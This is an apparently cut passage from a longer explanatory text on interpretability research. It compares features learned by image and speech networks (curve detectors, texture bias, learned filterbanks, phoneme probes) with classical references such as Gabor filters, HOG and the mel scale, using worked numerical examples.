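weight(x, y) = sin(2πx/λ) × e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

where x and y are distances in pixels from the centre, λ is the width of one light and one dark stripe together, and σ controls how quickly the stripes fade. With λ = 6 and σ = 2, the middle row of a five-by-five patch is −0.53, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 0.53. The rows above and below are fainter copies.

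To apply the filter, a program multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. The sum is 5.1 for a vertical edge with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and 3.2 for a diagonal edge. It is 0 for a horizontal edge or an area of uniform brightness, because the weights in each row add up to 0. Rotating the stripes gives a filter for edges at another angle.

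### SIFT and HOG

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) describe a patch of an image by how much edge it contains in each direction. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) call them probably the best-known family of classical features and give formulas for a version of each.

SIFT and HOG both start with the change in brightness at each pixel. Suppose a pixel's left and right neighbours have brightness 10 and 40, and those above and below have 20 and 60. The horizontal change is 30 and the vertical change is 40, so the gradient has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and an angle of 53°. SIFT uses eight directions, 45° apart, and splits the 50 between the two nearest, giving 41 to the 45° direction and 9 to the 90° direction. HOG uses 18 directions, 20° apart, and gives all 50 to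 the nearest one, 60°.

The program then adds up these amounts over a cell, for example a square of eight by eight pixels. A SIFT cell becomes eight numbers, and a block of four by four cells becomes 128. HOG uses blocks of two by two cells. The program divides each block's numbers by the length of the vector they form, so doubling the contrast of the image does not change the result. Finally, it reduces any number above 0.2 to 0.2, which stops one strong edge from dominating the description.

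### The old descriptors as networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote SIFT and HOG as convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Most steps in the two descriptors have a standard counterpart in such networks.

| Step in SIFT or HOG | Counterpart in a convolutional network |
|---|---|
| Measure the gradient along each direction | A small filter |
| Assign the gradient to directions | An activation function, but not a standard one |
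| Add up over cells and group cells into blocks | Fixed linear filters |
| Divide each block by its length | A special case of local response normalisation |
| Cut values at 0.2 | Weighted sums and the usual replacement of negative numbers with zero, since min(x, 0.2) = 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − x) |

The exception is the assignment to directions, which for SIFT they approximate as

h ≈ max(0, p − a‖g‖) / (1 − a)

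Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's strength, p is its component along the direction in question, and a is cos 45°, or 0.71. For the gradient in the example, this gives about 48 and 16 instead of 41 and 9, so the main direction gets 75% of the total instead of 82%. Even the approximation doesn't quite fit an ordinary layer, which subtracts a constant, not a multiple of the gradient's strength. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added special components for their experiments, and the results were numerically indistinguishable from those of the usual SIFT and HOG software.

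Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote SIFT and HOG as convolutional networks, which allows a direct comparison with learned networks. A convolutional network could have learned something close to SIFT, so if it learned something else, the reason lies in its training. They note that the filters in the rewritten descriptors are much sparser and simpler than those in learned networks.

Some of the resemblance is by design. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was built with local response normalisation, so it did not learn this similarity to HOG. A later network, VGG-VD-16, has no such layers and still performs very well.

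Because both kinds of system were in the same form, the researchers could also test them in the same way. They started from random noise and adjusted the image to make its description match that of a real photograph. The error is the squared difference between the two descriptions, divided by the squared length of the photograph's description. Over 100 photographs, the average error was 9.4% for SIFT and 36.6% for HOG, compared with 60.1% for an earlier tool made specially for HOG. When they changed HOG to split each gradient between two directions, as SIFT does, its error fell to 11.6%. In ordinary HOG, turning an edge slightly usually leaves it assigned to the same direction, so the search presumably gets too little information about how to adjust the image. A large error can therefore mean that a description is hard to match with this search, not that it contains less information about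 the image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi report that SIFT, HOG and the early layers of learned networks are all largely invertible. If an early layer retains enough information to rebuild the photograph, it also retains enough to compute HOG, so finding HOG there with a powerful probe is only weak evidence that the network itself computes it.

### Where first-layer edge filters come from

InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is a network that Google researchers designed in 2014 to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that its first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, as did the first layer of every other vision model examined. Nobody gave these networks Gabor filters to copy, so the agreement is independent, although it could still reflect the photographs, the architecture or the task.

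The best evidence that photographs alone are enough to produce such filters comes from a paper that predates these networks. *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes a program that learned to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, using as few patterns as possible for each. Although the program had no stack of layers and no categories to learn, its patterns became small striped patches at various angles, much like Gabor filters. Edges are so common in photographs that a few such patterns can describe most patches. The result shows that these filters can arise without training to name objects, though it doesn't prove that a classifier learns them for the same reason.

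The width of a network's first-layer filters limits the patterns they can represent. These filters are 11 pixels wide in AlexNet but three in VGG-VD-16. A three-pixel filter can represent an edge but is too narrow for the several fading stripes of a full Gabor filter, so VGG-VD-16 would have to build one out of several layers. A researcher who looked only at the first layer might wrongly conclude that the network had no Gabor filters.

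Scrambling the pixels of every training photograph in the same fixed order could separate the explanations. The architecture and the categories would stay the same, but neighbouring pixels would no longer come from neighbouring parts of the scene. If the striped filters disappeared, as seems likely, that would show that the architecture and the task alone do not produce them.

A match in the first layer is weak evidence about deeper layers, because they can use edge responses in many ways. HOG adds them up over a region, which roughly describes the region's texture. InceptionV1 combines them along arcs to detect curves, though experiments with images whose shape and texture conflict suggest that networks like it also rely heavily on texture.

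### Ten neurons that respond to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. A neuron here is one set of weights that the network applies at every position. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from that orientation.

The researchers drew their own test images, varying the orientation and radius of the curve. The labels were therefore facts about the image rather than judgements like Stockfish's score for king safety. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour had little effect, but a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Sharp angles also activated the neurons, though rounding an angle into a curve increased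 the response.

Photographs were harder to interpret. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images for neuron 379 without seeing its activations. The images that activated it strongly reliably showed curves, but such images are rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves produced little or no activation.

The researchers argue that strong activations should count for more because they have more influence on later layers. If a neuron has an activation of 10 for each of a hundred images and 500 for each of two others, both groups contribute 1,000 to its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output.

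Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron. To check, they traced which activations in the previous layer had excited the neuron, and found faint curves that the labeller had missed. They call the neuron a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. They may be right, but they used the network's own calculation to overrule the human label, and only where the neuron was active. A fairer test would be to enlarge images that did and didn't activate the neuron and have a second person label them without knowing which is which.

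Drawn curves are also limited because they test only what the researchers thought to vary. In these tests, neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a, looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which the drawings did not include.

No classical program could have supplied better labels for all the photographs. Cammarata and colleagues describe curve detection in natural images as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. They built a prototype that traces curves with InceptionV1's neurons, but they expect specialised classical algorithms to do this better.

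### Writing the detectors by hand

If people understand how a network detects curves, they should be able to write weights that do the same. The basic idea is to look for short lines along an arc, each tangent to the arc.

Suppose a simplified arch detector adds the outputs of three line detectors, one for a rising line on the left, one for a level line at the top and one for a falling line on the right. Each line detector gives 1 for a line at its own angle, 0.3 for a line 45° off and 0 for a line 90° off. The arch detector subtracts 2 from the total and replaces negative results with zero.

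| Shape | Left | Top | Right | Total minus 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight level line | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The real neurons follow a similar order. Before negative values become zero, neuron 379's activation is close to zero for straight lines and most negative for curves in the opposite orientation.

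Olah describes the full reconstruction as a "clean room" version of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program. Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that one author chose the weights without looking at the original network, and that the circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of each other, which Shah estimates reduces what people have to understand by a factor of about fifty.

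*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its hand-written neurons approximate the network's natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. Shah adds that the hand-written neurons, unlike the natural ones, were not robust to colours and textures. *Curve Circuits* therefore explains how the network combines lines into curves, but not everything that lets it find a curve in fur or foliage.

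It is less clear how much of InceptionV1's performance the hand-written neurons recovered. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, says that the researchers put these neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. Nanda gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his area of expertise. The list also treats how much performance hand-written curve detectors can recover as an open problem.

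A useful figure would also have to say how much the network loses without any curve detectors:

share recovered = (accuracy with the replacement − accuracy without the neurons) / (original accuracy − accuracy without the neurons)

Suppose the original network is right 70% of the time, deleting the ten neurons reduces this to 69%, and adding the hand-written ones brings it back to 69.8%. The replacement has recovered 80% of the loss. It has also restored the network to 99.7% of its original accuracy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the network with no curve detectors already reached 98.6%. Testing a cruder replacement as well, such as ten simple edge detectors, would help show how much of the recovery depends on curves.

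Even without that figure, the reconstruction is stronger evidence than a good probe score, because a person chose the weights based on an explanation instead of fitting them to the network's activations. A wrong explanation would probably have failed on the drawn curves. But that person had studied the network for a long time and knew what to aim for, so the success doesn't suggest that engineers would have arrived at this design on their own.

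### High-low frequency detectors

Olah's team examined the neurons one by one instead of starting with a list of features, so it found unexpected features as well as obvious ones like curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in the layer just before 3b that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. A typical trigger is a hummingbird's sharp head feathers against an out-of-focus background.

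The researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio between the two patterns. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

To find out how the network builds these neurons, they applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which McGrath and colleagues later used on AlphaZero's activations, to the weights coming in from the layer before. Two groups of neurons emerged, one that responds to fine detail (F) and one that responds to coarse patterns (C), both mostly regardless of angle. A detector with its fine side on the left then computes roughly

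F(left) − F(right) + C(right) − C(left)

If the feathers on the left give F = 0.8 and C = 0.2, and the background on the right gives F = 0.1 and C = 0.7, the sum is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The mirror image gives −1.2, which becomes zero. An evenly textured surface also gives zero.

The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Many respond the same way whichever side is blurred, which makes sense if they detect where one object ends and another begins. But high-low frequency detectors also respond within a single object, such as where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they aren't boundary detectors themselves.

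Schubert and colleagues found neurons similar to InceptionV1's in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of objects also had some likely candidates.

A researcher with only Gabor filters, SIFT and HOG as references would have had no name for these neurons, but the old tools may still hold the information needed to predict them. In HOG, a cell full of sharp feathers usually has larger numbers than a neighbouring cell of blurred background, and dividing the whole block by its length preserves the difference. A weighted sum of HOG's numbers might therefore predict the fifteen neurons quite well. The researcher would have lacked the idea of comparing detail across a line, which was new only in this setting. Schubert and colleagues point out that photographers call the look of out-of-focus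 areas bokeh, and that blur can serve as a cue to depth in virtual reality.

Looking at every neuron can still leave many of them unexplained. In 2020 Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The fifteen detectors are among the neurons that people managed to interpret. Olah also describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name individually.

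Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the ten curve neurons barely cover two large ranges of orientation, and thought that neurons responding to two orientations helped to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found the known curve detectors along with additional ones in the gaps. No single neuron corresponded to the additional detectors, so inspecting neurons one by one would have missed them.

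That study nearly went wrong because a popular copy of InceptionV1 for another software library had a small error in local response normalisation, a step that HOG also uses in a simpler form. The error significantly changed the network's behaviour. Researchers who compare features between studies need to check that they have the same network, just as they need to check which version of Stockfish produced their labels.

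### Texture instead of shape

The curve and boundary detectors fit a natural account of how a network recognises a cat, in which early layers find edges, later layers assemble them into outlines and parts, and the last layers recognise the shape. *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested this account with images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

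They counted how often people and networks named the shape, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet has ten curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves in careful tests, but it usually classifies an object by its surface texture when texture and outline conflict. Finding shape features inside a network therefore isn't enough to show that it recognises objects by their shape.

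This preference depends on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs encourages this less because texture alone is often enough to tell the categories apart.

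The method may somewhat exaggerate the networks' preference for texture. The researchers made the images by style transfer, which Mahendran and Vedaldi describe as finding an image that matches one picture's deep features and another picture's correlations between shallower features. Those features come from a network, so the procedure defines texture in a way that suits networks. VGG-16 gave the fewest shape answers, and style transfer usually relies on a network of the same family. That could be a coincidence, and the method can hardly explain a gap as large as 22% to 96%.

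Some hand-engineered features did describe texture. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the use of simple filter statistics for this purpose back to the work of Béla Julesz, and list textons, or basic elements of texture, among the classical descriptors. They also list the "bag of visual words", which records which kinds of local patch an image contains and largely ignores where they are. Hand-engineered features from the same field could therefore lead to different expectations about networks. A researcher who took the bag of visual words as the reference would have expected networks to rely on texture, while one who took outlines as the reference would have been surprised that they did.

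### Networks that learn to predict HOG

Some newer networks agree with HOG because they were trained to predict its output. *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced MaskFeat, a method that hides parts of an image or video and trains a network to predict a HOG description of the hidden parts from what is still visible. A program computes the descriptions, so no one has to label the data.

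The researchers compared five kinds of target, including raw pixel colours and the features of other trained networks. HOG worked particularly well for both accuracy and efficiency, and its normalisation step was essential. A likely reason is that a network can't predict the exact brightness of a hidden patch and gains little from trying, but it can often infer the direction of the patch's edges from the surroundings.

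If a probe finds HOG in the last layers of such a network, the agreement comes from the network's training targets. Similarly, Stockfish's first network learned from scores that the old formula had helped to produce, and some speech networks have learned from targets based on older speech features. The probe's result would confirm that the training worked, but it would not be evidence that learning image recognition leads networks to HOG.

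In MaskFeat, networks first trained to predict HOG went on to do well at recognising objects and actions, which they would not have done if HOG described images poorly. So HOG contains a good deal of what matters in an image, even if a network trained without it would represent the same things differently. Comparing probes for HOG on two networks, one trained to predict HOG and the other to predict pixels, would show how much of HOG the pixel-trained network had learned without being trained on it. Repeating the probes after both had learned to classify objects would show how much of HOG the HOG-trained network had kept.

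### How far the findings hold in vision transformers

Most of the evidence on individual features comes from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them, much as Leela's network passes information between the squares of a chessboard.

Vision transformers also have curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested features from a vision transformer on drawn curves of varying angle and curvature, following Cammarata and colleagues. For each angle, the test records the highest activation over all patches and curvatures. This shows which angles activate a feature most strongly, but not how wide a range of curvatures it responds to. A feature that reaches 5 for one curvature in ten and 0 for the rest gets the same plot as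 one that reaches 5 for all of them. Cammarata and colleagues had plotted angle and curvature separately, which would reveal the difference.

The same 2025 study also looked for position detectors, features that are active mainly in one part of the image regardless of what the image shows. It measured how much a feature's activity reveals about a patch's position. In an image with four patches, a feature that is always active in the top left patch and never elsewhere scores 0.56, while one active a quarter of the time in every patch scores 0. The study counted any feature above 0.05 as a position detector and found that these features were clearly separated from the others.

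Gabor filters, SIFT and HOG have no position detector, since they treat every part of an image alike. But a vision transformer normally receives a code for each patch's position along with its pixels. A position detector in the network may therefore just pass on what the engineers supplied, as a probe for threats may do in a recent version of Stockfish. The right baseline is the pixels together with the position codes.

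The preference for texture has changed more. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that its largest model chose shape in 87% of the conflicting images, which is much closer to the rate for people than to the rate for the networks of 2019. The model differed from those networks in size, architecture and training data, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the change. Still, it means we can no longer safely say that image networks in general rely on texture.

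*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, uses the features that researchers find in it. The researchers kept only the features in a circuit they had identified, switched off the rest, and then restored other features in order of their activation. With 3% of all features switched on, the model recovered 50% of its original output score. With 4% it recovered 98%, while three control conditions stayed between 22% and 24%. Restoring features hardly helped when an equally large random set of features replaced the circuit.

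The circuit was therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the score also depended on a few active features that the researchers had left out. A hand-written copy of the circuit alone, like the one made for InceptionV1's curve detectors, would presumably have been insufficient for the same reason.

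## Speech networks measured against the mel scale, pitch and phonemes

The counterpart to HOG in speech engineering is the mel filterbank, a fixed procedure that turns each moment of sound into a few dozen numbers. Most speech recognisers used it, or features derived from it, for decades. Researchers have compared it with the filters that networks learn from raw sound, and have probed deeper layers for mel features, pitch and phonemes.

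### From sound to MFCCs

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. The recipe has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the previous one. A frame contains 400 readings.
2. Compute the frame's spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy in, say, 40 overlapping bands. Each band has a triangular filter, which counts energy fully at its centre and less towards its edges.
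4. Take the logarithm of each total, so that doubling the energy always adds the same amount.

The centres of the bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which imitates how people judge distances between pitches. A common version of the formula is

m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. A tone of 1,000 Hz gives 2595 × log₁₀(2.43), or 1,000 mel. A tone of 4,000 Hz gives 2595 × log₁₀(6.71), or 2,146 mel, so four times the frequency is only about twice as high in mel. If 40 filters cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring centres are about 55 Hz apart near 200 Hz and about 290 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz.

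In *LEAF*, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) point out that scientists have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments behind it. They also note that a cube root or tenth root has worked better than the logarithm for some tasks.

Many older systems added one more transform, which produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs:

cₖ = Σ eⱼ × cos(πk(j − ½)/N)

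Here eⱼ is the logarithm from filter j and N is the number of filters. With four filters whose values are 4, 3, 1 and 0 from low to high frequencies, c₀ is their sum, 8, and c₁ is 4.46. If the values are 0, 1, 3 and 4 instead, as for a hissing sound, c₀ is still 8 but c₁ is −4.46. So c₀ measures overall energy, and c₁ measures the balance between low and high frequencies. Later coefficients describe finer variations in the spectrum, and engineers typically kept only the first 13 coefficients.

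This smooths the spectrum and removes some traces of the speaker's pitch. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) warn in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* that standard features may hide both pitch and formants (the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another).

### Measurements and categories

Some references in speech research are measurements. The fundamental frequency, F0, is the number of times per second that the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. A laryngograph can record this vibration at the speaker's throat. Researchers can compute a frame's energy, which listeners hear as loudness, directly from the recording.

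In linguistics, a phoneme is a class of sounds that a language treats as the same. The "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air, unlike the "p" in "spin". English treats the two sounds as one phoneme, but Thai treats them as two, so measuring the sound alone cannot determine the number of phonemes. Phoneme lists differ even for English. TIMIT, a collection of read American sentences, has 61 labels for speech sounds and silences, which researchers usually merge into 39. If a network distinguishes two sounds that share a merged label, the distinction does not raise its probe score.

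Mel features combine measurement and judgement, since the spacing of the filters reflects a disputed theory of hearing.

### Filters learned from raw sound

A network can replace the mel filters with a first layer that works directly on the pressure readings. Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, trained such a network on over 2,000 hours of speech and matched the accuracy of one with log-mel features. Weiss's slides about this work, *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms* (2015), describe the learned filters as mostly like an auditory filterbank. Most respond to a single band, and the bands are wider at higher frequencies. However, about 20 of the 40 filters were below 1,000 Hz, compared with about 10 for the mel scale.

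According to Zeghidour and colleagues, these filters started out as gammatones, which are hand-designed imitations of the ear's own filters. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the starting weights rather than from the network rediscovering what engineers knew about hearing.

SincNet, Ravanelli and Bengio's network for identifying speakers, raises the same problem. It has 80 filters of 251 weights each but learns only each filter's lower and upper frequency limits, which is 160 numbers instead of 20,080. The limits started at mel-scale values. After training, the filters together were most sensitive in three frequency regions. One matched voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The others were around 500 Hz, the average first formant, and between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where some second formants lie.

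Training presumably created these peaks, since evenly overlapping mel filters would not have them. But Ravanelli and Bengio compare the peaks with an ordinary network's filters, not with SincNet's starting filters, so we can't tell how far training moved SincNet's filters. The ordinary network had no clear peaks at the formants, yet on the larger of two datasets its error rate was almost as low, 1.00% against SincNet's 0.96%.

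LEAF, the network that Zeghidour and colleagues built for many kinds of sound, also learns a centre and a width for each filter. Its filters are Gabor filters, here waves that fade out over time instead of stripes that fade out across an image. The filters started at mel spacing, and after training on a large collection of everyday sounds they "do not deviate much" from it. The clearest differences were at the ends of the range. For instance, the lowest filter was centred at 60 Hz instead of 100 Hz. Zeghidour and colleagues take the small movement as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

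Their own comparisons suggest another explanation, that training barely moves the filters because a filter's exact position hardly affects accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy was 73.9% with mel filters followed by a logarithm, and 74.6% with learned filters and the same logarithm. Keeping the mel filters but replacing the logarithm with a learned form of compression gave 76.4%, and learning the filters as well added nothing.

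The learned compression also stayed near its starting point. It takes roughly the nth root of each value, where n began at 2.0 and ended between 1.9 and 2.6. Zeghidour and colleagues see this as support for the cube root that earlier engineers had used, although a cube root means n = 3, which is outside that range.

### Four starting points

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested whether filters end near the mel scale because that scale works well or because they started there. They trained LEAF-style filters from four starting points: the mel scale, the similar Bark scale, even spacing in hertz ("linear") and random positions. The two tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species.

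They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far each filter moved. The distance is 0 if the filter's response is unchanged and 1 if the old and new responses don't overlap. For example, if a filter splits its response equally between two neighbouring bands and then shifts up by one band, the distance is 0.71. A small shift in hertz can therefore produce a large distance if the filter is narrow.

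| Start | Distance moved, speech | Speech score (F₁), fixed filters | Speech score, learned filters | Distance moved, birds | Bird accuracy, fixed filters | Bird accuracy, learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% | 71.5% |

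If training led towards the mel scale, the filters that started with linear spacing should have moved towards it. On the speech task, they moved less than filters with any other start, and they scored best. Someone who had tried only linear spacing could have concluded that the network had learned it from the data. So when filters start at the mel scale and stay there, that is very weak evidence that the mel scale is right, even for speech.

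Anderson and colleagues blame the training method, which they think leaves the filters too close to where they started. They argue that if it worked properly, all four starting points would lead to similar scores. The low speech score from the random start supports this argument. But the other three speech scores are nearly equal, so the filters' exact positions may not matter much when the spacing is reasonable, because later layers can adapt.

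Ordinary log-mel features also did well, scoring 0.847 on the speech task, higher than any of the fixed filters in the table. On a second measure, they beat all the learned filters too.

Random starts gave different results depending on the training task. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained SincNet and LEAF filters to classify labelled sounds, and separately to recognise which short segments came from the same recording, a task that needs no labels. They write in the introduction that with labels the filters end up in similar places from any start, but they report in the results that the filters keep a spacing similar to the one they started with, which agrees with Anderson and colleagues.

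Without labels, the filters moved much further and ended up almost evenly spaced in hertz. LEAF then recognised spoken commands with 76.1% and 75.8% accuracy from two kinds of random start, and 75.0% from a mel start. A network can therefore do without the mel scale on this task, but the differences are too small to show that random starts are better, since results from a single kind of start varied by up to 3.3 points.

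### Evidence that survives a random start

In *Speech Acoustic Modeling from Raw Multichannel Waveforms*, Hoshen, Weiss and Wilson provide the best evidence that a speech network can arrive at something like the ear's frequency scale. They trained 40 filters on 400 hours of spoken searches, starting either from gammatones at mel spacing or from random weights. The trained filters looked similar in both cases. Most covered a single frequency band, and the bands were narrower and closer together at low frequencies. On clean speech, the error rate was 27.1% starting from gammatones and 27.2% starting from random weights.

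One likely reason these filters moved so freely when LEAF's did not is that Hoshen and colleagues let the network learn every weight of each filter, while LEAF could only change a filter's centre or width. A LEAF filter centred at 300 Hz with a standard deviation of 50 Hz has a response of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², at 800 Hz, so training receives almost no signal that the filter would be more useful there. With free weights, a filter can gain sensitivity at 800 Hz without passing through the frequencies in between. In early experiments with LEAF, Zeghidour and colleagues also tried filters with free weights that started at mel spacing, and these ended up spiky and widely spread.

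Hoshen and colleagues' result supports a general preference for detail at low frequencies in speech recognition, but not the mel formula. They say the filter spacing doesn't exactly match it, and Weiss's count of 20 filters below 1,000 Hz fits a different auditory scale somewhat better. They also copied the rest of the hand-engineered system, including the 25-millisecond window, the 10-millisecond step and the logarithm, so the filters were the only part of it left for the network to learn. Removing the logarithm raised the error rate on clean speech to 28.5%.

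They compared the trained filters by eye. It would be better to train free filters from mel, linear and random starts, match up those with similar centre frequencies, and measure the distance between the final filterbanks. Small distances would show that training produces similar filters from all three starts, and the next step would be to check how close those filters are to the mel scale.

### Layers that resemble mel features, phones and words

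Many newer speech networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts by filling in stretches of sound hidden during training. They are given no labels for phonemes or words, so researchers look for both in the networks' layers.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with mel features using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of a layer's activations and of the mel features that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and combines the correlations into one score. They also measured how much information each layer carries about which phone (individual speech sound) or word is being spoken. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*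 (2022), Pasad and colleagues extended the method to other networks and checked whether layers with high scores for phones or words also did better at tasks that depend on that information.

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, summarise these and related studies. Low layers mostly contain acoustic and speaker information, and the middle layers contain the most information about phones and words. The top layers specialise in whatever the network was trained to predict.

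Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, found much the same order using linear probes on four networks' responses to 27 spoken stories. For most of the networks, mel features were easiest to predict from the lowest layers, changes in the spectrum over time from slightly higher ones, and words from the upper-middle layers. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, phonemes were easiest to predict from the uppermost layers, although linguists usually place them between sounds and words.

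A good match between mel features and a speech network's low layers is weak evidence that the network learned anything like the mel scale, because those layers are only a few processing steps from the audio input. Running the same comparison on an untrained copy of the network would show how much training contributed to the match.

### HuBERT's inherited targets

HuBERT is trained on targets derived from MFCCs. A program computes MFCCs for every frame and groups frames with similar values into clusters, and the network learns to predict the cluster numbers of frames hidden from it. If a probe finds MFCCs in this network, the agreement is inherited from the training targets, as with the image networks that learned to predict HOG.

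In the second stage of training, a new network is trained from scratch to predict clusters of the first network's activations at layer 6. The finished HuBERT was therefore never trained on MFCC targets itself, though the first network was. Stockfish's later networks have a similar history.

A network trained with MFCCs may also inherit phoneme distinctions from them, because clusters of MFCCs already separate some phonemes, such as a vowel and a hissing "s". wav2vec 2.0 receives raw sound instead and learns to pick the right description of a hidden moment from several wrong ones. It also learns the descriptions themselves, so MFCCs can't explain any phoneme distinctions that can be read from the network.

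### When pitch and phonemes become readable

Tanibata and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on 960 hours of audiobooks and saved copies from step 100 to step 650,000. HuBERT's first training stage took 250,000 steps and its second took 400,000. For each of five properties, they then trained a small nonlinear probe on each of the 12 layers of each copy. The table gives the score at the best layer, measured as r² for F0 and as an F₁ score for the other four properties.

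| Property | Early in training | HuBERT at the end | wav2vec 2.0 at the end | Best layers at the end (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 in hertz | 0.82 (step 10,000) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 (step 100) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7, 5 |
| Boundaries between phones | 0.65–0.68 (step 100) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4, 1 |
| Which syllable is stressed | 0.58–0.60 (step 100) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7, 8 |
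| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 (step 100) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9, 8 |

Pitch and boundaries were readable almost from the start, while phoneme identity became readable only gradually. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order in which properties become readable depends on how far they are from the sound itself, since boundaries and phonemes both concern individual speech sounds but follow opposite courses. The result for stress is the least certain, because the test material was only 4.6 minutes long.

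After 100 steps a network has learned very little, so its high early scores come more from the architecture and the sound than from learning. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. The boundary scores also need to be compared with a baseline that ignores the sound. The networks produce one set of activations per 20-millisecond step, and a predicted boundary counts as correct if it is within one step of a real one. If phones lasted exactly 80 milliseconds, real boundaries would be four steps apart, and marking every fourth step from a random starting point would be right three times out of four. Real phones vary in length, so the true baseline is lower, but a score of 0.65 may not require much information about boundaries.

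Phoneme identity has no such problem, and the clearest result is that HuBERT's best layer for phonemes differed between its two training stages. It was layer 5 after 250,000 steps with MFCC clusters as targets, and layer 9 in the second-stage network after the same number of its own steps. Tanibata and colleagues attribute the difference to the targets, which changed between stages while the training objective and number of steps stayed the same. In wav2vec 2.0, whose type of target never changed, the best layer had settled at 7 or 8 by step 20,000.

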